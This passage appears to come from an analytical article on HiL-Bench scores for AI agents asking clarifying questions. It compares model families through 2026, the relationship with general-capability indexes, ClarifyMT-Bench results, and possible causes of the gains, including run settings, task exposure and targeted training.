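| GPT-5.3-Codex | April | 4.3 | 2.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | April | 9.7 | 3.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | April | 39.7 | 5.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 32.3 | 5.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 65.3 | 5.2 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | September | 62.3 | 5.3 |
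| GPT-6.1 Terra | December | 68.0 | 5.0 |
| **Gemini** | | | |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February | 35.3 | 5.6 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | June | 27.7 | 5.3 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | September | 41.5 | 5.7 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | September | 62.0 | 5.3 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | October | 50.3 | 5.6 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | December | 55.3 | 5.5 |

All three families improved a great deal in less than a year, but unevenly. The Claude models scored between 35% and 42% until Fable 5 reached 56%. The next two releases barely improved on that, and then Fable 5.2 reached 77%. OpenAI's scores rose from 10% to 40%, fell to 32%, and then doubled from there.

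Some of the smaller changes in score are probably due to chance. If two models have margins a and b, the margin for the difference between them is roughly √(a² + b²), or about 8 points for most pairs in the table. The falls from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 (6.3 points) and from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol (7.3 points) are within this margin, but the fall from Gemini 4 Argon to Gemini 4 Carbon (11.7 points) exceeds it. There is also no clear leader, since Grok 4.7 (76.0%) and Muse Ember 1.0 (74.0%) are both within the margin of Muse Wonder.

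### Small gains in recall, large gains in score

Because an agent must resolve every blocker to pass, gains compound, and the score exaggerates changes in how well models ask. If an agent resolves all four blockers in a task with probability r⁴ and always finishes the job once it has the answers, its pass@3 over three independent runs is

1 − (1 − r⁴)³

| Blocker recall (%) | Expected pass@3 (%) |
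|---|---|
| 20 | 0.5 |
| 40 | 7.5 |
| 60 | 34 |
| 70 | 56 |
| 80 | 79 |
| 90 | 96 |

Raising recall from 60% to 80% raises the expected score from 34% to 79%, almost the whole difference between Gemini 3.1 Pro and Muse Wonder. Raising recall from 20% to 40% is an equal improvement at finding gaps but barely changes the score. A model family could therefore get steadily better at asking while its scores stay flat for a long time and then rise sharply.

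The formula is crude, but it fits the two models in the paper that were better at asking questions. On the database tasks, Elfeki and colleagues measured a recall of 62% for Opus 4.6 and 60% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. From those values, the formula predicts scores of 38% and 34%, exactly what the two models got. The formula fails badly for GPT-5.4, which had a recall of 23% and scored 17% instead of the predicted 1% or so. GPT-5.4 probably resolved every blocker in a few easy tasks and almost none in the rest.

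A higher pass@3 also doesn't mean that a model asks only necessary questions. Only Ask-F1 penalizes needless ones, so a model could climb the leaderboard by asking too many. In the original runs, GLM-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each solved about 20% of the tasks, but GLM-5.1's Ask-F1 was 30% and Gemini 3.1 Pro's was 43%.

### When the stronger model scores lower

This section compares these scores with the Intelligence Index, a broad measure of general capability that covers many of the same models. The testing firm Artificial Analysis publishes the index, which combines several tests. According to Raschka (2026), the current version gives equal weight to knowledge work, coding, science and general questions. Raschka also warns that scores from different versions may differ because the tests changed, so each comparison below uses scores from only one version.

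Gemini 4 Carbon shows the clearest mismatch between general capability and HiL-Bench rank. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) ranks it first on the company's index with a score of 59, nine points above Argon. On HiL-Bench it ranks 22nd, well below Argon, although both ran there at medium reasoning effort. Its gains on the index came mainly from complex reasoning, knowledge and science, none of which requires a model to notice that only the user has the answer.

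GPT-5.6 Sol also does worse on HiL-Bench than its general scores would suggest. In July, Artificial Analysis (2026) placed it within one point of Claude Fable 5 overall and ranked it first among coding agents, but on HiL-Bench it is 24 points behind Fable 5 and no better than Opus 4.6. The table adds pairs of models from Artificial Analysis' September index and from MEO Advisors' *AA Intelligence Index* (2026), which reproduces Artificial Analysis' June scores. The first model in each pair has the higher index score but the lower HiL-Bench score.

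| Pair | Lead on the index | Deficit on HiL-Bench | Margin for the deficit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon, Gemini 4 Argon | 9 | 11.7 | 7.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, GLM-5.3 Flash | 5 | 24.0 | 7.8 |
| Claude Opus 5, Muse Spark 1.3 | 3 | 9.9 | 7.5 |
| GPT-5.4, MiniMax M3 | 2.1 | 28.6 | 6.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Opus 4.7 | 4.1 | 6.3 | 8.0 |

Only the last reversal could easily be chance. However, these are selected pairs, and the overall relationship is positive. Eleven models on the leaderboard have September index scores, some of which come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). For these models, the correlation between the index and HiL-Bench is 0.74, though with so few models the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.25 to 0.93. Without GPT-5.6 Sol, which causes much of the scatter, the correlation is 0.90.

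In the June scores, the correlation across nine models is only 0.26, with an interval from about −0.5 to 0.8. Those models were all within ten points of one another on the index, which makes any relationship hard to detect. But their HiL-Bench scores ranged from 4% to 42%, so models of similar general capability differed in how they handled missing information.

The September correlation is also weaker evidence than it looks that general capability explains the results. Newer models score higher on almost everything, so the two measures would rise together even if developers had separately trained models to ask questions. The reasoning settings also differ, since Artificial Analysis mostly ran models at their highest effort, while several HiL-Bench entries used medium.

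Models that solve nearly all complete tasks still fail many incomplete ones. Scale Labs reports that Claude Opus 5 solves 99.4% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro V2, a newer version of the set that supplied half of HiL-Bench, and that Gemini 4 Argon solves 99.2%. On HiL-Bench, they solve 57% and 62%, respectively. The comparison is loose because the other half of HiL-Bench is database queries and Opus 5 ran the coding tasks in Claude Code. Even so, poor programming can't explain much of such a large gap.

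### Larger models and reasoning models in conversation

Comparing models of different sizes within a family better isolates the effect of capability. In *ClarifyMT-Bench*, Luo, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested ten models in short conversations without tools. They collected 1,020 ambiguous requests, such as "Tell me how to reach London", and continued each one with six types of simulated user reply to the first clarifying question. The model should answer if the user supplies the missing detail, or refuses to and tells the model to proceed. It should ask again if the user is vague, changes the subject, contradicts themselves or states something false.

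The table shows the percentage of the time that eight of the models made the right choice. The first column covers the opening request, where asking is always right. The other columns cover the turn after the user's reply. o3 and DeepSeek-R1 are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before replying.

| Model | Asked at the start | Answered when it should | Asked again when it should | Average over the six users |
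|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 87 | 85 | 45 | 58 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 79 | 77 | 74 | 75 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53 | 46 | 84 | 71 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 83 | 55 | 88 | 77 |
| GPT-4.1 | 78 | 55 | 81 | 72 |
| o3 | 72 | 56 | 68 | 64 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 65 | 51 | 83 | 72 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 85 | 59 | 74 | 69 |

In the last column, the larger model does better by 17 points for Qwen and six for Llama, and Luo and colleagues conclude that larger models consistently do better. But the small Qwen model was more likely than the large one to ask a question at the start. It did worse afterwards because it tended to answer as soon as the user had replied, even when the reply was useless.

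The averages also overstate how well the models judge when to ask again. Four of the six users call for another question, so a model that asked again every time would score 67%. Llama 3.1 70B, the best model in the study, scored only ten points higher, and o3 scored below 67%. Most models seem to lean towards either asking or answering instead of judging each reply. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for instance, asked again in 94% of the cases that called for it but answered a precise user only 37% of the time.

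Reasoning did not reliably help. After the user's reply, o3 scored eight points below GPT-4.1, and R1 scored three points below V3, because the reasoning models were quicker to answer when the user was unhelpful. But at the start, R1 asked for clarification far more often than V3. Neither comparison isolates the effect of reasoning, since the models in each pair also differed in training. All four models are now well behind the leading ones.

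Luo and colleagues also greatly improved small models' decisions without making the models larger. They split the decision into steps, so that the model lists what is still missing, works out what kind of user it has, and then decides whether to ask. On the turn after the user's reply, this raised Llama 3.1 8B from 71% to 88% and Qwen2.5 7B from 58% to 88%, above every unassisted model in the study. The steps name the six kinds of user in the test, which is help that a deployed assistant would lack. Still, the result suggests that the small models had more ability than they normally used.

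### What could explain the rise

General capability must explain some of the improvement, since it is spread across many developers and an agent has to understand a codebase before it can tell which facts are missing. The gap between complete and incomplete tasks has also narrowed, as expected if the skill comes with capability. Opus 4.6 solved an average of 80% of the HiL-Bench tasks with full information, and even by its higher leaderboard score it dropped about 42 points when it had to ask. Fable 5.2 can have dropped by at most 23 points, since no model can solve more than 100% of the tasks.

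But capability alone doesn't explain the timing. When GPT-6 Astra came out, it scored four points above GPT-5.6 Sol on the Artificial Analysis (2026) index, but twice as high on HiL-Bench. Fable 5 was also four points ahead of Opus 4.8 on the same index, and 21 points ahead on HiL-Bench. Compounding could turn a modest improvement in recall into jumps of that size, but it can't explain why GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 were so far apart on HiL-Bench when they were nearly equal on the index, or why Carbon fell behind Argon.

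Changes in settings account for part of the rise. Opus 4.6 solved about 25% of the tasks in the paper but 38.3% on the leaderboard, and Gemini 3.1 Pro rose from about 20% to 35.3%. The text beside the leaderboard still gives the old figures. Someone evidently reran these two models under different conditions, and they gained 13 to 15 points without retraining, more than chance would readily produce. The scores for GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 still match the paper. If nobody reran them, part of the 30-point jump from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 comes from a change in the test. Codex's gains in HiL-Dynamics show how large such effects can be.

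Newer models may also have been trained on the tasks. Scale has published 200 of the 300 and kept 100 private, and the leaderboard score combines them. Memorizing the public tasks could explain only part of the highest scores. Muse Wonder solved 239 tasks, so even if it had memorized all 200 public ones, it must have solved at least 39 of the 100 private ones. That is about the rate Opus 4.6 achieves on the whole benchmark, and Muse Wonder's actual rate on the private tasks is probably much higher. The same calculation gives a minimum of 32 private tasks for Fable 5.2. It gives no useful minimum for GPT-6 Astra, which solved fewer than 200 tasks.

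Scale Labs has a rule that it features a model only the first time its developer encounters the prompts. Seven Claude models are on the HiL-Bench leaderboard, so the rule can't mean that each developer gets only one attempt, and it offers limited reassurance. Meta's Muse models hold three of the top six places, and *Life After Llama* reports that Meta bought 49% of Scale in June 2025, so Scale is not disinterested. Nothing indicates that Meta had special access, and models from Anthropic and xAI are statistically tied with Muse Wonder. Separate scores for the private tasks would largely settle whether earlier exposure to the tasks inflated any scores. Blocker recall on the public tasks would too, because a model that had memorized the answers could succeed without asking for them.

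Targeted training is the best explanation for the differences between equally capable models, although the evidence for it is circumstantial. HiL-Bench's own reward and CLEAT both improved smaller models, so developers certainly had ways to do it. A developer could even have trained on HiL-Bench's public tasks. That would count as exposure, but the model might still have learned something that helped with the private tasks, as Elfeki and colleagues' model did with held-out tasks.

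The developers haven't disclosed enough to show how much they did to improve their models' handling of ambiguous tasks. Anthropic said early in 2026 that it trains Claude to ask about such tasks, but the next few Claude models showed no clear improvement. OpenAI's score doubled with GPT-6 Astra, which the company describes as asking when the answer could change the outcome. It doesn't say what produced this behaviour, which could be a new reward, better general training or a standing instruction.

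The older evidence also suggests that these differences come from training rather than capability. Qwen 3 Coder is a capable model but never asked an optional question in Ambig-SWE, and GPT-5.6 Sol may be a more recent example. To separate the two causes properly, a developer would have to train one base model with and without rewards for asking, then test both versions on the private tasks under the same settings.

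Whatever its cause, the rise shows improvement in only one skill under favourable conditions. GPT-6 Astra solved 65% of HiL-Bench but completed few of the much larger assignments in SWE-CoWork.
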